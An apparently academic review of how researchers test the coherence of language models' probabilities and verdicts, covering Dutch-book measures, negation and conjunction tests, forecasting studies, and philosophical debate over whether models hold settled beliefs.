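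Doubling every bet doubles the guaranteed gain, so the size of the gain is arbitrary unless the stakes are limited. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore records only whether a Dutch book exists. Andrews limits the total stake to 1, so that the gain measures how incoherent the probabilities are. With a third of a unit on each bet, the guaranteed gain in the example is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067.

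With more propositions, a computer can find the best bets by linear programming, a method for making one quantity as large as possible when all the limits on it are linear. Let bᵢ be the stake on proposition i, negative if the bettor sells the bet, Pᵢ the model's probability, and zᵢ either 1 or 0 depending on whether the proposition is true. The program maximises the guaranteed gain g under two limits:

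- Σ bᵢ(zᵢ − Pᵢ) ≥ g for every consistent pattern z
- Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest gain also equals the smallest amount d for which the whole set can be made coherent by moving each probability by at most d. In the example, lowering p and q by 0.067 and raising r by 0.067 gives 0.733, 0.633 and 0.367, which just satisfy the condition. The largest gain therefore measures how far the probabilities must move, whereas revision cost counts how many verdicts must change.

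In an early, simpler test of this kind, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr checked models for logical consistency on tasks with no known answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) then applied the betting idea to negations, conjunctions and other selected links between forecasts. It treats the model's probabilities as prices in a simulated market, and a check fails if a trader can guarantee a profit of at least $0.01 when the market's subsidy is $1. This market penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The linear program covers every link in the set at once.

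### Four readings of a model's probability

A tester can obtain a model's probability for p in at least four ways:

- The yes-rate comes from asking the same question many times.
- The first-token probability is the probability of "yes" as the first token of the answer, usually rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to one.
- The stated number is the figure the model writes when someone asks how likely p is.
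- A probe is a small classifier trained to estimate whether p is true from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

If a model answers in one word at temperature 1, the share of its answers that are "yes" should nearly match the first-token probability of "yes". The two can differ widely if the model reasons before answering, because the first-token probability then leaves out the effect of the reasoning. It also leaves out replies that begin with some other word. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) found that "yes" and "no" together usually received about 97 per cent of the first-token probability in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. On questions about whether either of two labels applied, their combined share was below 80 per cent in three cases out of ten.

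A model's yes-rate does not measure its confidence, because a model that puts p at 70 per cent may answer yes every time. In the earlier example of hedged answers, the stated probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.49 are coherent, but a model that always gave the more likely verdict would have incoherent yes-rates of 1, 1 and 0.

Models write their stated probabilities as text, and they favour certain figures. In the study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B stated 960 probabilities but used only eight different values. Two of them, 0.05 and 0.95, made up 70 per cent of the answers.

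Li and colleagues mention probes trained for negation consistency, so that their estimates for a claim and its negation add up to about one. Such a probe could do well on a negation test even if the model's own answers contradicted each other. A tester would need to check a different logical relation, such as conjunction, to learn anything from the probe.

### Negation: one model, two results

Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial "typed-decision" model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three labels, only one of which applies. In 100 items, the labels described how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first entails the second. The other 60 were medical research questions. For every label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities,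 and each pair should add up to one.

| Source of the probability | Average distance from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Pairs on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 67% | 42% |

The last column shows how often rounding at 0.5 would give the same verdict on a claim and its negation, so the table scores the same answers both as probabilities and as verdicts. Jev looks better on verdicts if an error of 0.1 counts as a failure, while Qwen's stated numbers look equally good either way. If a model gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.3, the rounded verdicts are consistent, but if it gives both 0.54, the verdicts contradict each other even though the error is smaller. Whether probabilities cohere better therefore depends on how much error the tester tolerates and how many answers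 lie near 0.5.

The two readings of Qwen also failed in opposite directions. The first-token readings amounted to "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in only four. The stated numbers amounted to "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in ten. For the label "entailment", the first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the claim that it applied and 0.42 for the claim that it did not, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. A tester who used only one reading would misjudge the model's general tendency.

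Random variation explains little of Jev's negation error. When Li and colleagues repeated identical requests, variation in Jev's answers produced an average error of only 0.013. Wording may explain more. They also described "not X" as "either Y or Z", which means the same when exactly one of the three labels applies. Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation error.

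Small errors in individual probabilities add up over larger sets of related questions. Jev's probabilities for single labels were about 0.05 too high on average, so its three separate probabilities added up to 1.14. When a multiple-choice question covered the same labels, its probabilities always added up to one, as the format requires.

### Conjunctions and opposite outcomes

A similar excess appears in general-purpose models. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave sixteen models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the chances of success and failure, which should add up to 100 per cent. The average total ranged from 92.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash and exceeded 100 for fourteen models. When the scenario stated the relevant rate, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", the average error disappeared.

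A total above 100 is good evidence that a model's probabilities for success and failure are incoherent. It is little evidence of whether the model is optimistic or pessimistic, because the total is the same whichever outcome the model overrates. Cho and Koshiyama nevertheless interpret a total above 100 as optimism. They count Claude Haiku 4.5 as optimistic, though in a smaller trial the model put success at just under 50 per cent on average and failure at about 56.

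They also tested whether five models followed the rule that "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it. Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5 per cent of cases and Mistral Large in 10 per cent. The paper describes the test as 50 items in one place and ten sets in another, so these rates may reflect very few errors.

The test is also easy to pass, because it checks only the upper limit on a conjunction. The incoherent tenant probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 would pass, since 0.3 is lower than the other two. A model that gives conjunctions too low a probability would get a perfect score.

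The same five models did much worse when the researchers added evidence step by step. Their estimates moved in the wrong direction 28 to 33 per cent of the time in English. This is a weaker sign of incoherence, because the probability axioms alone don't determine which way a piece of evidence should move an estimate.

### Stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested whole sets of forecasts. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into one of four ranges. The four ranges can be combined into 14 events, and the models gave a probability for each event to four decimal places, in a separate session for each. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date, then used linear programming to find the largest guaranteed profit.

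In one set of answers, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for either. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor could buy those two bets, sell the third and make a guaranteed profit. With a third of a unit on each bet, the profit is 0.011.

The average profit per unit staked was 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. These profits correspond to average corrections of up to 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts and up to 20 for Mistral's. Rounding to four decimal places could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

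GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, and averaging the five answers reduced its incoherence only modestly. Most of its incoherence therefore did not come from random variation between repetitions.

Linked questions made the forecasts less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about two stocks together, the average guaranteed profit for GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024, more than its entire error on the original test. Part of such a rise is inevitable, because adding questions can never reduce the largest guaranteed profit. But incoherence was also higher when they linked the questions more closely without changing the number.

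The same model became almost perfectly coherent when one prompt contained all 14 questions. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers worse. This suggests that the model can make its forecasts coherent but doesn't when asked for them one at a time. Jev's negation error, by contrast, was the same whether Li and colleagues sent its questions individually or in groups of ten.

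Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a note that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70 per cent. If this note accompanies the questions about both an event and its complement, and pulls both estimates towards 70 per cent, the two will add up to more than 100 per cent. An expression of optimism had a similarly large effect, and even a remark about the user's phone battery level increased incoherence.

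### The law of total probability

The models in Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, had to reason about an unknown fact that affects the answer. For example, a newspaper reports that a factory will not close, and the model does not know whether the newspaper is careful or careless. The probability that the factory closes must equal the average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

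P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

In one item, the correct probabilities give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate calls, then compared each model's direct answer for the total with the total implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

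Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings. This let him separate gaps that persist across wordings from "rewording noise", which changes from one wording to the next:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
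| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but more of Gemini's persists, so averaging over several wordings would help GLM more. The estimates of the persistent gap are imprecise because they come from only 83 cases. The statistical evidence for a persistent gap is clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

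GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its implied ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9, which are small errors for most purposes. All seven models were nearly coherent on simpler items that stated every number. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words such as "usually", where Haiku's average gap reached 0.80.

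Each model's probabilities for the possible states of the unknown fact typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, so a tester who checked only those totals would have missed most of the incoherence. Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. This was true between models, where GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900, and also within a model when one wording of a question led it to reason for longer.

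### Does incoherence predict error?

Incoherent probabilities always contain some avoidable error. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0) and averaging the results. In the betting example, the repaired probabilities of 0.733, 0.633 and 0.367 have a lower Brier score than the original 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 in all four possible outcomes. The guaranteed improvement is small, though. When both premises are true, the repair lowers the original score of 0.207 by only about 0.004. The remaining error depends on the outcome.

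In practice, the association is stronger than this guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their fifteen models by coherence and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. But comparisons between models may only show that more capable models are both more coherent and more accurate. The training data for some of the fifteen models may also have included the stock returns, and memorising them would make a model's forecasts both accurate and coherent.

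Potash's results are more useful because they compare answers from the same model. The correct probability was known for every item. Larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. The ratios for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 mean little, because these models had only two and four gaps above 0.5, respectively.

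Part of this association is unavoidable, as Potash notes. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Another part probably comes from mixing easy and hard items. Across all the models, the direct answer's average error was 0.09 when the prompt stated every number and 0.69 when it described them in words, and the gaps were generally larger in the second group too. The gap can still help someone who doesn't know which questions are hard, because they can measure it without knowing the correct answers.

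A gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong, just as an inconsistent set of verdicts doesn't show which verdict to reverse. When the gap was large, the estimate built from the parts was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini, but only 28 per cent of the time for Haiku. Always choosing that estimate would therefore improve Gemini's answers and worsen Haiku's.

### Coherent and wrong

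Probabilities, like verdicts, can be perfectly coherent and badly mistaken, because coherence depends only on how they relate to one another. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent, and whose probabilities for all other events are consistent with that. No one can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but anyone who bets on ordinary returns will win money from them.

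Coherence also differs from calibration. A model is calibrated if 70 per cent of the claims it gives a probability of 70 per cent are true, and likewise for every other probability. Kato constructs a case in which the answers to each question are perfectly calibrated but are always incoherent when taken together. In the tenant example, suppose half the tenants broke the lease. A model correctly assigns 1 to p for those who did and 0 for those who didn't, but always assigns 0.5 to ¬p. Half the claims that received 0.5 are true, so that answer is calibrated too. Yet the two probabilities add up to 1.5 for the tenants who broke the lease and 0.5 for the rest.

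Incoherent answers can still prove that a model is miscalibrated, but the calibration error they prove is usually smaller than the incoherence. In another of Kato's examples, the answers to a claim and its negation are 3/16 away from coherence on average, but they prove a minimum calibration error of only 1/16 when each question is checked separately. Kato also calculated minimum errors for four real systems, including Jev, on two sets of classification problems. All seven combinations of system and problem set that met the conditions for the full test gave a positive minimum, from 0.029 to 0.194. A minimum of zero would have meant only that the answers did not refute calibration.

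## Does incoherence show that a model has no settled view?

A model may seem to have no view of a dispute if it says that the tenant broke the lease and that the breach was serious, but that eviction is not justified. The argument is that part of believing something is accepting what follows from it. If the model's first two verdicts have no effect on the third, they don't function as beliefs and may be no more than plausible sentences.

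One version of the argument rests on interpretationism, a theory of belief that Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. On this theory, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are close enough to what one would predict of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. No rational agent who accepts the linking rule would answer "yes, yes, no", so there is no obvious set of beliefs to attribute to a model that does.

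A single contradiction can't be enough to rule out belief, however, because then people would have no beliefs either. Smolin and Wilder point out that people show the same failures as language models: their decisions change with the framing of a problem, their actions don't match what they say, and the probabilities they give violate the axioms of probability. People have vague beliefs, and turning these into exact numbers or decisions introduces errors. The argument therefore has to be about how much incoherence a believer can have, though this comparison covers only the kinds of contradiction and doesn't show that models contradict themselves as rarely as people do.

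The argument also fails to distinguish random variation from fixed contradictions. A model whose verdicts change from sample to sample is unsettled, but a person who gave the same contradictory answers every time would be confused rather than undecided.

### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it. A contradiction between a model's answers cannot show whether the model is irrational or arational. The model may have conflicting beliefs, or it may be a kind of system to which the standard doesn't apply.

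One test for belief is whether a state is supposed to be true. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant isn't mistaken if they aren't, but someone who believes they are the head chef would be. The internal states of a pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, fail this test. They work as intended if they help the model predict the next token, even if they represent the world falsely. The model's training text is also full of contradictions, so a model that reproduced them would be predicting well.

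Further training in which human raters reward truthful answers can turn a model's internal states into beliefs, because being true becomes part of their function. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen if a model received images from a camera, or if its developers chose its training text for being true. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model with such beliefs ought to be consistent. In their view, people ought to be consistent too because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

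Hofweber and colleagues' argument is weakest in its step from rewards to truth. They concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and they note that raters also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness and elegance. Their account also makes belief depend on a model's history. Two models could have learned from the same true text and give identical answers, but only the one whose developers selected the text for its truth would clearly count as having beliefs. An interpretationist would reject this, since the two models are equally predictable.

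Even if a model is subject to a norm of consistency, its contradictions are hard to interpret. They could be failures of rationality or accurate copies of contradictions in the training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose distinguishing these possibilities by training a new model on text with a known amount of incoherence. They report that in a companion study of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text, and they take this largely as evidence that rational norms have an effect. But a model that had only learned to copy its text would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

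### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

To apply norms of coherence to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to get from probabilities of tokens to probabilities of propositions. They call theirs the Minimal Assent Connection. Someone asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". This total is as(p). The total for replies that dissent is ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then:

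cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model asked about the lease assents with probability 0.54, dissents with probability 0.06 and otherwise says it can't give legal advice. Its credence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9, because refusals are not counted. For replies such as "I am quite sure that p", Hofweber and colleagues count the assent to p but not the claim to be sure, so that a tester can check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

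By design, the definition does not require the credences for p and ¬p to add up to one, which allows a direct reply to the argument from incoherence. Each credence exists independently of the others, so a model with credences of 0.9 in both p and ¬p has two strong beliefs that it ought not to hold together.

In practice, a tester can use only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's first token. That reading made Qwen3.8-27B look much less coherent about negations than its stated numbers did, so the formula may make a model's beliefs look more confused than they are. It can also exaggerate their strength, because how often a model says yes doesn't measure its confidence. Hofweber and colleagues add that the method fails for a model that can lie, since it measures only what the model is disposed to say.

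### Can one belief explain many answers?

To avoid relying on any single prompt, Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that influences many different answers. They then ask whether some of a model's answers predict the rest.

They used three settings: whether a patient has kidney disease and should have a test for it, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher. Each setting had 500 cases, and they put 16 prompts to the model about each case. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed:

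log-odds of a yes = a + b × log-odds of z

The constants a and b can differ between prompts but stay the same across cases. The model can therefore be too cautious about bets, for example, as long as it is consistently so.

For highly capable models, this single number predicted the held-out answers well. The predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

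This helps explain some apparent contradictions. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is favourable whenever the probability is above one third. If the model accepts such bets only when z is above 0.7, its answers appear to conflict but depend on the same belief. Such conflicts were much less common in the most capable models.

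These results are good evidence that capable models have something like a settled view on individual questions. They don't show that views on different questions fit together, because all 16 prompts for a case concern the same unknown fact. A model could have three settled views that conflict, with a z of 0.9 for p, 0.9 for q and 0.1 for r, even if each number predicted its answers perfectly.

### The model as a mixture of views

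Another reply is that a model has several views. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) describes a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, much like the three-view case in which views A, B and C are equally likely. It defines the probability that one statement entails another as one minus the total probability of the views in which the first is true and the second is false. In the three-view case, p entails q with probability 2/3, because p is true and q is false only in view B. The statement "p and q" entails r with probability 1, because every view obeys the linking rule, so contradictions arise only between different views.

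Wu and colleagues can't observe a model's views directly, so they measure how much its answers change when they add an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, then calculated cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

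C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

The distance runs from 0 to 1. The tests covered 16 models on six benchmarks and ten more models on one of those benchmarks. Answers to questions with a higher C3 were more likely to be right. The table shows how often the score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over the 16 models. The comparison method, self-consistency, measures agreement between repeated answers to an unchanged prompt.

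| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

Chance is 0.5, so C3 was barely informative on the statistics questions. This may be partly because they include a cluster of questions on which models were stable but wrong.

A high C3 also doesn't show that a model has only one view, because C3 measures whether the mixture of views is stable. If a model is evenly split between yes and no both with and without the added sentence, the two distributions are identical and C3 is 1. In the three-view case, the model would get a perfect score on all three questions as long as irrelevant remarks left the three views equally likely.

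### Whose judgments are they?

If a model is a mixture, a tester has to decide what the judgment set belongs to. One candidate is the whole mixture, which could count as accepting only what every view accepts. In the three-view case, it would then have no verdict on p, q or r. It would still accept "p or q" if that were on the agenda, since each view accepts at least one of the two. This judgment set is consistent but contains little about the eviction.

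A second candidate is the single conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people who use a language model talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether it has a real mind. He ties the quasi-agent to the memory of a conversation rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this account, two conversations that disagree about the lease are like two people who disagree, and neither has contradicted itself, so only a joint session could reveal an incoherent quasi-agent.

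But no view has been selected when a conversation starts. In the three-view case, the yes-rate for q starts at 2/3. If the model answers yes to p, view C is ruled out and the yes-rate for q falls to 1/2. If it then answers yes to q, only view A remains and it must answer yes to r. The resulting judgments are coherent, but random sampling selected them. In a related experiment, Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning, continued from that point several times and compared the resulting beliefs. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so they think it is sometimes useful to distinguish an individual instance's beliefs from those of the underlying model.

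A third candidate is the model under one system prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that attributing beliefs to language models is often useful for predicting them, but warns that context easily changes those beliefs and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If each system prompt creates a different character, the extra contradictions that Subramaniam found between configurations are disagreements between characters, but those he found within a configuration still need another explanation.

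The best choice of unit depends on why someone is asking. To explain what a model says next, the conversation is the most useful unit, because earlier answers help produce the next one. To decide whether a product is reliable, it makes more sense to look at the model under the product's system prompt. If a landlord and a tenant get incompatible answers from the same legal assistant, the inconsistency is still a problem for them, even if they spoke to different quasi-agents.

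### How stable is each belief?

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) treats being settled as a matter of degree. In its example, a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is less stable because the model hasn't ruled out a competing answer.

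They test the stability of a belief P by having the model take other statements as given, one at a time, using only statements it doesn't disbelieve. Stability is the share of these statements that leave the model's degree of belief in P above a set threshold. If P stays above the threshold for 80 out of 100 statements, its stability is 0.8. To estimate this, they trained probes to sort a model's internal states into "true", "false" and "neither", using statements with invented names as the "neither" examples. They then applied the probes to single statements and to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They used 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

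Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Confidence in a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of nearly equal confidence and challenged the model three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more on average for the less stable beliefs. The effect was clearly positive in only 11, so this is modest evidence. A different way of estimating the conditional probabilities also pushed the stability scores towards 1, though it ranked the beliefs similarly.

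In the same study, no model had fully coherent probabilities for more than 0.206 per cent of the pairs of statements, and some had them for none. This is less damning than it sounds, because full coherence is a strict requirement. For each pair, the probabilities that "Given x, P" is true, false or neither have to fit the corresponding probabilities for P and x. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, the conditional counts as "neither" whenever x is false, so each of its three probabilities can differ from the one for P by at most the probability that x is false.

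For example, suppose P has probabilities of 0.97 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.02 for neither, and x has a 0.01 probability of being false. The conditional then has to fall within these ranges:

- True: 0.96 to 0.97
- False: 0 to 0.01
- Neither: 0.02 to 0.03

A measurement that is off by two percentage points will usually miss at least one of the ranges. The ranges are often this narrow because the statements in the test are ones the model believes or at least doesn't reject. The wording may also contribute, because x comes before P in the sentence and can make the whole sentence look more like "neither".

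Nearly every pair of beliefs fails the coherence test, including pairs about the locations of well-known cities, so the test cannot separate settled views from unsettled ones. The distance from coherence is more informative. It was typically small, at 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. These figures can understate incoherence, however, because Dies and colleagues checked one pair at a time, and probabilities that fit together in pairs may still conflict as a whole.

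### The preface paradox

Even a careful thinker may have reason to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. An author is 99 per cent sure of each of the 100 claims in a book, but writes in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the probability of at least one mistake is about 63 per cent. The author seems right to believe both the preface and every claim, but the 101 beliefs are inconsistent. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

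The Lockean thesis, which Dies and colleagues build on, can make the paradox precise. It holds that believing something means giving it a high enough probability. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the author believes all 101 statements. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the author doesn't believe the preface, whose probability is only 63 per cent. But the paradox returns in a longer book, because with 459 independent claims the probability of at least one mistake also exceeds 99 per cent.

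The author's beliefs are also stable. Learning that the book contains a mistake lowers the probability of each claim only from 99 to 98.4 per cent. Learning that one particular claim is true leaves the others at 99 per cent and the preface's claim that there is a mistake at about 63 per cent. With a threshold of 60 per cent, all 101 beliefs therefore have a stability of 1, even though they cannot all be true.

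A model that gives 100 well-supported verdicts and then agrees that at least one of them is probably wrong has contradicted itself. To avoid the contradiction, it would have to deny that it makes mistakes or withdraw a verdict that is very likely correct, and either would be worse. This is a serious objection to requiring full consistency over a large agenda. The set-consistency rate would count this judgment set as a failure, but its revision cost is only 1, meaning that changing one of the 101 verdicts would make the set consistent.

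The excuse applies only to large agendas. At least one member of an inconsistent set is false, so the members' probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. In a set of 101 statements, an average doubt of about 1 per cent is enough. In the tenant example, the inconsistent set {p, q, ¬r} has only three members, so the average doubt must be at least one third. A model that is 99 per cent sure of p and of q should be at least 98 per cent sure of r, whether or not p and q are independent, so it has no good reason to answer no to r.

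This reply works only if the linking rule is explicit and beyond dispute. If the model can doubt the rule, the rule joins the inconsistent set as a fourth member, and the average doubt needed falls to a quarter. A yes must also express real confidence, because hedged answers scored as yes or no can conflict even when the probabilities behind them are coherent. A tester can prevent this by telling the model to answer yes or no only when it is more than two-thirds sure, and "undecided" otherwise.

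When the agenda is large, the tester can check the size of the unsat core, the group of conflicting verdicts that a solver returns. If the smallest core has 80 members, the model may be a good but fallible judge. If it has three, and the model was confident about all of them, the preface paradox does not excuse the conflict.
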